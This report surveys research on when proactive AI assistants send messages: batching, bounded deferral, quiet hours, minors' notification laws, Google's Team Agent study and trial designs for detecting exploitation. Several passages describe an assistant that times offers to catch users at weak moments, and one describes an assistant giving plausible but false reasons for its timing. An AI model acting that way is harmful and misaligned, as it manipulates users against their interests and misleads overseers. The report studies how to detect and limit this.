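Batching means holding notifications back and delivering them together at fixed times. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 237 smartphone owners in India. After a week of normal notifications for everyone, the researchers randomly assigned each person to two weeks of notifications delivered as usual, every hour, three times a day (9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or not at all. Everyone could still open apps to read their messages. The table gives the differences from the group with normal notifications, in standard deviations.

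| Outcome | Three batches a day | Hourly batches | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling interrupted | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.74 |
| Inattention | −0.65 | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56 | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Feeling productive | +0.58 | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| Fear of missing out | +0.43 | +0.32 | +0.60 |
| Anxiety | +0.17 | +0.19 | +0.56 |

A randomly chosen person who got notifications in three daily batches had about a two-in-three chance of being more attentive than one who got them normally. People with three batches also unlocked their phones about a third less often. They worried more about missing something but were not significantly more anxious. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but changed little else, so the long gaps between batches may matter more than the bundling.

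The researchers compared 28 outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also excluded 108 people who answered too few surveys. The evidence on batching email is mixed, according to *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*, a study of a Dutch financial services organisation.

Sending messages in batches at fixed times suits assistants, and several already collect news into a morning brief. But fixed times stop the model from choosing when to send a message only if each message has to go into the next batch. An assistant that finds the coat at 10 a.m. and can pick the batch may skip the one at 3 p.m. and wait for the one at 9 p.m.

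Batching also delays messages. With the three daily batches that Fitz and colleagues used, a message that arrives at a random time waits 4.5 hours on average and up to 12 hours. If an airline cancelled a 7 a.m. flight at 9.05 p.m. the night before, the passenger would hear about it at 9 a.m., two hours after the plane was due to leave.

### Switching notifications off

In a study by Fitz and colleagues, people who received no notifications felt the least interrupted, but they were more anxious than people with normal notifications and no more attentive. Fear of missing out statistically accounted for the extra anxiety, although that doesn't prove it was the cause. The study's app gave people no way to change the setting. In an earlier experiment by Kushlev and others, people silenced their own phones and could undo this at any time, and their attention improved.

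Pielot and Rello asked 30 volunteers to turn off notifications for a day. The volunteers felt less distracted and more productive, but some became anxious because they could not reply as quickly as others expected. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) points out that turning off notifications is common advice with little evidence behind it.

Silencing an assistant may cause less anxiety than silencing a phone, because nobody is waiting for a reply to an assistant's suggestion about a coat. That changes once the assistant also tracks flights and bills, because a single off switch blocks the useful alerts along with the offers. Every assistant needs an off switch, but people who depend on its alerts are unlikely to use it.

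### Waiting for a break, up to a deadline

Bounded deferral means holding a message until the person reaches a break in what they are doing, but never past a deadline:

sending time = next break or deadline, whichever comes first

Fitz and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey in which people did tasks such as editing text. Those who received notifications at random intervals during the tasks felt more time pressure and frustration than those who worked undisturbed, but those who received them only between tasks did not. Yahoo! JAPAN's scheduler also waited for breaks, and users responded faster.

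For manipulation, the length of the deadline matters most. Suppose breaks come at random, 20 minutes apart on average. The share of messages that reach a break before the deadline is then:

share = 1 − e^(−deadline in minutes ÷ 20)

A break comes within 10 minutes for 39% of messages, within 30 minutes for 78% and within an hour for 95%. Waiting longer than an hour adds almost nothing, so a company could not defend delaying the coat offer by 13 hours as politeness.

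Bounded deferral should therefore carry over well if the longest delay is about an hour for ordinary messages and much shorter for urgent ones. The assistant should also use the person's activity, such as leaving a meeting, to detect breaks, rather than the predicted chance of a click. Even then, bounded deferral doesn't help with an offer that first comes up at 11 p.m.

### Frequency caps and quiet hours

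A frequency cap limits how many messages a person can receive in a day or week. Pinterest's weekly budgets cut messages without reducing use of the site, but Twitter's stronger filters reduced its number of daily users. With a single cap of three messages a day, an assistant that has sent three suggestions by noon can't send a flight alert at 4 p.m. Separate caps for each type of message would work better, for example one shopping suggestion a week and no limit on alerts.

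Quiet hours, when no messages may arrive, would block the 11 p.m. offer. But if clicks rise through the evening and quiet hours start at 10 p.m., a model trained on clicks will tend to send the offer at 9:55 p.m.

Claude's optional quiet hours apply to visits that the user starts. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* explains that users choose the days and the start and end times. If they open Claude during those hours, they see a reminder that they set the time aside, and they can choose to continue anyway. This may help someone who opens an assistant late at night out of habit, but Anthropic describes no effect on messages that Claude sends. For a proactive assistant, quiet hours would also need to hold back the messages it sends.

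### Night-time limits for minors

California and New York have both passed laws against sending minors certain notifications at night, but neither limit is in force.

California's law applies to services with an "addictive feed". These services need a parent's consent to send notifications to users they know are minors between midnight and 6 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays from September through May, according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27002*. From January 2027, the law would apply to all users except those the company has reasonably determined are adults.

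A federal court blocked these notification limits on 31 December 2024 after NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued. The judge found that NetChoice was likely to succeed in arguing that the limits violate the right to free speech, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The limits were not at issue in the appeal that followed, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). Despite the ruling, the state has been writing detailed rules for the limits. In May 2026, the California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) listed them among the duties that begin in January.

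New York's limit takes effect on 25 January 2027. It forbids notifications "concerning an addictive feed" to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent, according to the New York State Senate's *Overnight notifications*. The state published its final rules in July 2026, and NetChoice's *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* suggests the group may challenge them too.

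Most assistants fall outside both laws. Each state defines an addictive feed as one that uses data about a person to select media that other users have made or shared, and an assistant that writes its own messages has no such feed. New York's law also applies only if people spend at least 20% of their time on the platform in such feeds, as Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* explains.

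An assistant built into a social media app is a harder case. California's law covers any notification from a company that runs such an app, so it might include a late-night message from the assistant, while New York's law covers only notifications about the feed. Neither law would protect the adult in the coat example.

A law limiting the use of personal data might survive in court more easily than one limiting the hours when companies can send notifications. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the judge who had blocked the notification limits refused to block California's limits on using personal data to rank minors' feeds. He found that TikTok, Meta and Google had not shown that their feeds express a message, because the algorithms only predict what will keep each user engaged. The same reasoning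 might allow a state to restrict the use of personal data to time messages, but no court has ruled on that.

### Google's AI teammate

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on unprompted messages from an assistant. Developers at Google built Team Agent, which could join group chats, comment on documents, file bug reports and start private conversations. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used it over five months, during which it sent over 11,000 responses. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, choosing some who liked it and some who didn't.

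Team Agent had many of the controls people propose for assistants. Every team member signed a consent agreement before the agent joined. Teams could list the people it was allowed to message privately, and anyone could add the tag #NoAgent to keep it from reading a message or document.

Reactions were still sharply divided. One person called the assistant a "lifesaver", and another was pleased when it found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month. But it also sent someone a private message criticising the tone of a sarcastic joke. One participant said they now felt they had to be "super positive all the time" to avoid such complaints, and another thought the team might be using its chat less.

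Better timing would have solved only part of the problem with Team Agent. It left so many mistaken comments on one team's documents that developers arrived to a pile of alerts the next morning and lost working time, so holding the comments for a morning batch would not have helped. Team Agent also interrupted ordinary debates to suggest a meeting, and people then had the awkward task of declining a meeting with a colleague that neither had wanted. Similarly, an assistant that offers to buy something leaves the user to refuse.

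The consent process also failed in practice. One participant could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages, although the list existed for that purpose. Qadri and colleagues note that such a list depends on how a team's administrator sets it up and explains it.

They recommend four main remedies:

- An assistant should start with little freedom to act unprompted and gain more as it proves reliable.
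- Teams should decide for themselves whether to adopt it.
- Software should clearly mark what the assistant did on its own.
- People should be able to undo those actions easily.

The researchers did not test these remedies, and interviews with 17 employees can't show how common each reaction was. Clear marking and easy undoing should suit personal assistants too, especially those that can pay for things. Letting an assistant earn more freedom is riskier. If it earns the right to send more messages through clicks or quick approvals, it can do so by catching people at weak moments. It should earn that right through actions that people still approve of later.

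### Consent, settings and reasons

Asking permission for each type of message gives users more control than asking once for everything. A user could accept flight alerts and refuse shopping suggestions. But permission gives users little control if they grant it without noticing. Selland (2026), in *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI*, describes a talking fitness coach that he had apparently agreed to while updating his phone. He needed several workouts to find the setting, and then had to turn the coach off separately for each type of exercise. Separate permissions therefore work best when every type of message is off by default and a single switch can turn them all off.

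Twitter's tests suggested that few people change notification settings. There are no known figures for assistants, but a hypothetical example shows why the default matters. If 5% of 1,000 users change a setting, a limit on late offers protects 50 of them when it is off by default and 950 when it is on by default. People may not look for such limits even when they would help. Participants in the batching trial did not notice the benefits that their own daily answers had shown.

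Users also need accurate information to choose how often an assistant may message them. Fitz and colleagues found that people received far more notifications than they thought, and wanted about half as many as they thought they received. An assistant should therefore show, next to the frequency setting, how many messages of each type it sent last week.

The limit also has to be on a settings page, not just in a conversation. One participant in Google's study said they asked Team Agent to respond less often and it replied "Sure", but they had no idea where the agent's memory had recorded the change.

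Showing users the reason for a message's timing could reveal a suspicious delay, for example "Found at 10 a.m., sent at 11 p.m. because you often tap at this hour". The scheduling system would have to produce the reason from its own records, because a language model writing it afterwards could give a plausible explanation unrelated to the real one. Few users will read these reasons, but researchers and regulators could check them in bulk.

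A company could also keep data about sleep, mood, money worries and past late-night purchases out of the model that chooses when to send messages, since that data could help it find moments when a user is easier to persuade. The model could still use calendar entries and deadlines, which help an assistant avoid bad interruptions. This is only a partial solution, because a late hour and repeated phone unlocks can reveal much the same thing. Removing data can also make an assistant less useful. Google kept private conversations with Team Agent out of the agent's work in group chats, and one participant complained that the agent therefore could not act on background information given in confidence. For offers, it is safer not to use the timing model at all.

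### Sorting messages by what is at stake

No single limit suits both a message about a cancelled flight and one about a discounted coat. The following rule sorts messages by what the user could lose. It is an inference from this evidence, and nobody has tested it.

| Message | When it may arrive | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent alert, such as a cancelled flight or suspected fraud | At once, despite caps, batches and quiet hours | It contains no offer |
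| Routine news or reminder | At a break within an hour, or in the next batch | It counts towards a cap |
| Purchase or new subscription | At a time the user has chosen | At any other time, the user must confirm the next day before the assistant pays |
| Emotional appeal, such as a companion app writing that it misses the user | Only at a time the user has chosen | None |

Under this rule, an assistant that finds the coat at 10 a.m. can't hold the offer until the user is likely to click. It has to send the offer at the next time the user has set aside for shopping, even if that is 11 p.m.

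Next-day confirmation protects people less than a chosen time does. In the invented example from the discussion of click rewards, 90 people clicked at a low-deliberation moment, then later endorsed 36 of those clicks and regretted 54. Suppose each click approves a purchase, and the next day people confirm all the purchases they would endorse and a third of those they would regret. Regretted purchases fall from 54 to 18, and endorsed minus regretted purchases rises from −18 to +18.

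But the company would still make 54 sales at the low-deliberation moment, compared with about 43 at the reflective one. A system rewarded for confirmed sales would therefore keep choosing the low-deliberation moment. In this example, that incentive disappears only if people confirm fewer than one in 11 of the purchases they would regret.

The rule is hardest to apply to urgent alerts. The passenger with the cancelled flight gets the news at once, but a replacement flight may cost money, and the last seat could be gone by the next day. The rule therefore needs an exception for purchases that an outside event has made urgent. A shop's claim that its sale ends at midnight would not qualify, because the seller sets that deadline. The user may miss a real discount, but losing 20% off a coat is usually much less serious than being stranded at an airport. A reminder to cancel a free trial before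 it renews tonight should count as urgent, since it protects the user's money.

Any exception for urgent messages gives a company a reason to label its offers as urgent. To prevent this, the label should depend on a short list of outside events, such as an airline notice or a bank's fraud warning, and not on a model trained on clicks. Users could also mark an alert as not urgent, and after a few such marks the assistant would have to treat that type of message as routine.

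## How could one test whether an assistant exploits weak moments?

Digital health apps also choose when to message people, but they do it to help them reach a goal, such as walking more or giving up smoking. Researchers call this a just-in-time adaptive intervention. The app uses changing information about a person's state and surroundings to decide whether to offer support now, and what kind. To find out whether these messages work, researchers developed a type of experiment that could also test whether an assistant exploits weak moments.

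### Vulnerable or receptive

*Advancing mobile health interventions*, from the d3c research centre at the University of Michigan, defines vulnerable people as those at risk of a bad outcome, such as lighting a cigarette, and receptive people as those likely to engage with support. Someone with an anxiety disorder may be most vulnerable while giving a presentation, but can't read calming advice on stage, so an app should send it beforehand. The best time to send a message also depends on its content. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* suggests that breathing exercises may help most during acute distress, while prompts to seek support from others may help most when people feel ready to act on them.

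A moment when someone needs help can also be an opportunity to sell them something. *A Gambling Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention* lists cravings among the triggers of gambling and argues for support in real time. A betting company that detected the same craving could offer a free bet.

### Randomising each message

A micro-randomised trial randomises whether or when to send a message, often hundreds of times per person. In the procedure described in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021), researchers fix a set of decision points in advance, the app makes a random choice at each one, and the researchers then measure a short-term outcome. Because the choice is random, the moments with and without a message should be alike on average, even in things nobody recorded, such as tiredness. The app makes no random choice when a message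 would be unsafe, for instance while the person is driving.

In HeartSteps, a six-week trial with 44 adults, an app could suggest a short walk or a brief break from sitting at five times of day. Each time, it sent a suggestion with a probability of 0.6, according to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018). The app therefore made up to 210 random choices per person.

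A walking suggestion added an average of 59 steps (24%) over the next half hour. At the start of the trial it added 271 steps, more than doubling the count, but the effect shrank over time. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. Qian and colleagues warn that people can get so used to notifications that they stop noticing them, so a one-week trial of an assistant could give a misleading result.

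HeartSteps randomised whether to send a suggestion. To measure the effect of timing, researchers would have to send every message and randomise when it goes out.

### More replies, but not always more benefit

Künzler, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the State-of-Receptivity for mHealth Interventions*, studied 189 people who used Ally, a chatbot that encouraged walking, for six weeks. Ally opened each conversation with a greeting, mostly at random times within set periods. It sent about 13,900 greetings, and people answered 21% of those on iPhones and 25% of those on Android phones within ten minutes. They replied most often between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., so the study doesn't support the idea that people are easiest to reach late at night. They also replied more when they had repeatedly unlocked their phones in the last five minutes, which the researchers thought might reflect boredom.

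Participants who scored higher on neuroticism replied within ten minutes more often. The researchers linked this to earlier work connecting neuroticism with addictive phone use, and proposed separate models for groups such as neurotic people. A health app could use such a model to send them shorter messages, but a shop could use it to find customers who struggle to ignore their phones. People who replied more also met their step goals more often, but this is only a correlation, since a good day may make people both walk and reply more.

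*Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2020) then tested trained models on 83 new users over three weeks. For each message, the app chose at random whether to send it at once or let a model wait up to half an hour for a receptive moment. With a model trained on the earlier study, the share of greetings answered within ten minutes rose from 28.4% to 39.2%. A second model, which kept learning from each user, produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. When the researchers compared messages to the same people, the first model still raised the share from 27.6% to 37.7%, so differences in who replies don't explain the gain.

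But a flaw in the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. If a model found no receptive moment within 30 minutes, the app sent the greeting anyway, and the researchers counted it as randomly timed. This moved messages sent after a run of moments classified as unreceptive into the comparison group. Suppose people answer 30 of 100 greetings under either method. Of the model's 100 greetings, 80 are sent at moments it selected and get 26 replies, and 20 are sent after the deadline and get 4. Moving those 20 to the other group gives reply rates of 32.5% for the model and 28.3% for random timing, so the model looks 15% better even though it made no difference. A trial of an assistant should keep every message in its randomly assigned group.

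A reply to a greeting also doesn't show that someone's health has improved. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026) randomised notifications at 187,517 moments among 287 people with high blood pressure. Notifications about diet nearly doubled use of the app within an hour but did not lead people to choose more low-salt food over the next day. Notifications about exercise did not increase the number of steps people took in the next hour.

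Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, randomised both the type of mental health tip that 373 people received and the three-hour window in which it arrived. On average, none of the six types raised mood ratings by more than 0.06 points on a nine-point scale. In the full trial of 1,121 people, outcomes did not differ significantly between those whose tips an algorithm chose and timed, those who got random tips and those who got none. People reported slightly better moods after late-afternoon messages, but the researchers attribute this to the time of day, not the tips. In a trial that asks people about their choices at different hours, a similar time-of-day difference could be mistaken for an effect of message timing.

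### A trial for an assistant

No known trial has applied this method to an assistant's offers, so the following design is a proposal. Each time the assistant finds something that can wait, such as the coat at 20% off for a week, chance assigns the message to one of three times within the next 24 hours:

- the moment the company's timing model picks
- a random moment within the hours when the user permits messages
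- a time the user has set aside for such offers

A test could show people the same offer, with the same words, price and buttons, at moments the model picks, at random moments, and at times the users choose. Comparing the model's moments with the random ones shows the effect of the model's timing. Comparing either with the user-chosen times shows whether people do better when they choose the time, although someone who expects an offer at 6 p.m. may read it more carefully just because they expect it.

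| Measure | What to record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Taps and approved purchases | Whether the person is glad |
| Next-day endorsement | Whether the person would make the same choice again | People who don't answer |
| Reversals | Refunds, cancellations and undone actions | Regretted purchases that people keep |
| Task completion | Whether the job got done, such as a finished refund claim | Whether the user still wanted it done |

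The assistant should wait until an hour the user picked beforehand to ask whether they endorse their decision. If it asked exactly 24 hours later, someone who bought a coat at 11 p.m. would answer at 11 p.m., perhaps just as tired as before.

People may shop more carefully if they know a study is about regret. With ethics boards' approval, Mishra and colleagues told participants that the study was about physical activity and emailed them its real purpose afterwards. Researchers testing an assistant could be more open by telling participants that message times will vary, but not how each time is chosen. They should leave out loans, bets and anything else where one bad decision could do lasting harm.

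### Regretted clicks per message

The main outcome should be the number of regretted clicks per message sent. Timing changes who clicks, so comparing the share of clicks that people regret would mean comparing different groups of people. In this invented example, each row represents 1,000 messages.

| Moment | Clicks | Regretted clicks | Share regretted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 10 | 20% |
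| Picked by model A | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Picked by model B | 100 | 20 | 20% |

Model A leads to slightly fewer regretted clicks than random timing, but it looks harmful when judged by the share of clicks that people regret, because it mostly misses people who would have been glad to click. Model B looks harmless by the same measure, even though it doubles the number of regretted clicks, because it also doubles endorsed clicks, from 40 to 80. Only counts per message give a fair comparison, since the messages were assigned at random and the clicks were not. Researchers should report both regretted and endorsed clicks per message to show the benefit as well as the harm.

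### How many messages it would take

Suppose people regret 20% of their clicks at random moments and 30% at picked ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

answers = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 follows from the chosen 80% power and 5% significance level. The formula gives about 290 answers per group. If people click on 5% of messages and a quarter of those who click answer the question, getting that many answers takes 290 ÷ 0.25 ÷ 0.05 = 23,200 messages per group, or about 70,000 for all three.

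With the same click rate, the main outcome would be 15 regretted clicks per 1,000 messages at picked moments and 10 at random ones. Detecting this difference takes slightly more messages, about 25,000 per group, because the number of clicks also varies by chance. A company with millions of users could easily send that many. Smaller differences take far more messages to detect, such as about 235,000 per group to distinguish a 23% regret rate from a 20% one.

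These figures treat every answer as independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The *MRT-SS Calculator* (2016) calculates sample sizes for trials that randomise the same people repeatedly.

Missing answers are a bigger problem than sample size. If only a quarter of clickers answer and 30% of those regret their click, the share of all clickers with regrets could be anywhere from 7.5% to 82.5%. People who feel foolish about a purchase may avoid the question. Researchers could pay a random sample of clickers to answer, and check whether refunds follow the same pattern as the answers.

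### Which results would count

An assistant is probably exploiting weak moments if the moments it picks lead to more regretted clicks per message than random ones, and endorsed clicks do not rise enough to make up for it. More refunds at the picked moments would strengthen the case. To check whether haste is the cause, researchers could make a random half of buyers confirm their purchase the next day. If most of the extra regret disappeared in that group, people had probably bought too quickly.

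If the moments the assistant picked brought more clicks that users endorsed and no more that they regretted, that would be evidence against exploitation, provided the trial was large enough to detect a difference that matters. Finding no difference in 500 messages would be very weak evidence. Researchers should decide how large a difference matters before they see any data.

Model B is harder to judge because it raises both regretted and endorsed clicks. It may simply reach people when they have time to respond, and whether that is good for them depends on how much worse a regretted purchase is than a missed one. If people regretted equally often at random moments and at moments the model picked, but less often at times they chose themselves, the model would not be exploiting anyone, though the company would still have a good reason to let users set the time.

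### What outsiders could do

Researchers without a company's help could ask volunteers to donate logs of when the assistant's messages arrive and what the volunteers do next. Katevas and colleagues collected notifications from people's own apps in a similar way. When a shop changes a price publicly, researchers could also compare the time of the change with the time of the message, and would notice a 13-hour delay. But such logs can't show what a volunteer would have done if the message had arrived at another hour.

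An app on volunteers' phones could provide that comparison by delivering a random half of an assistant's offers at once and the others at random permitted times. The batching trial by Fitz and colleagues showed that an app can hold back notifications and deliver them later. Randomizing the delivery would make this a real experiment on the company's timing, although the app could only delay messages. If paid volunteers answered 80% of the questions, each group would need about 7,250 messages. With one offer a day, 500 volunteers would receive enough for both groups in 29 days.

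Test accounts could show whether clicks influence the timing of offers. Researchers would set up two sets of identical accounts, tap offers only in the morning on one set and only late at night on the other, and record when new offers arrive. If the night-time set then received 60% of its offers at night and the morning set 40%, about 94 offers per set would be enough to detect the difference. But this test can't measure whether people regret their purchases, and the accounts lack the real mail and phone use that an assistant may rely on. The company may also forbid such accounts.

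In the EU, researchers can also ask some companies for their records. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. These risks include effects on mental health, and researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, according to the law firm RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). Researchers get only the data that is necessary and proportionate, as the Croatian regulator HAKOM notes in *Verified Researchers and Data Access*. They must also first check whether publicly available data would be enough, according to the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Public data would not be enough to study an assistant's private messages.

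Researchers should ask for the possible sending times, the model's estimate for each, and a record of any random choices the system made. A bandit algorithm makes such choices, so a company's logs may already contain a small experiment on timing.

However, Article 40 covers only very large services, and many assistants may not qualify. The article also gives researchers access to data, but not the power to change when messages go out or to ask users what they regret. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that legal, technical and organisational barriers hinder research even on the platforms the article covers.
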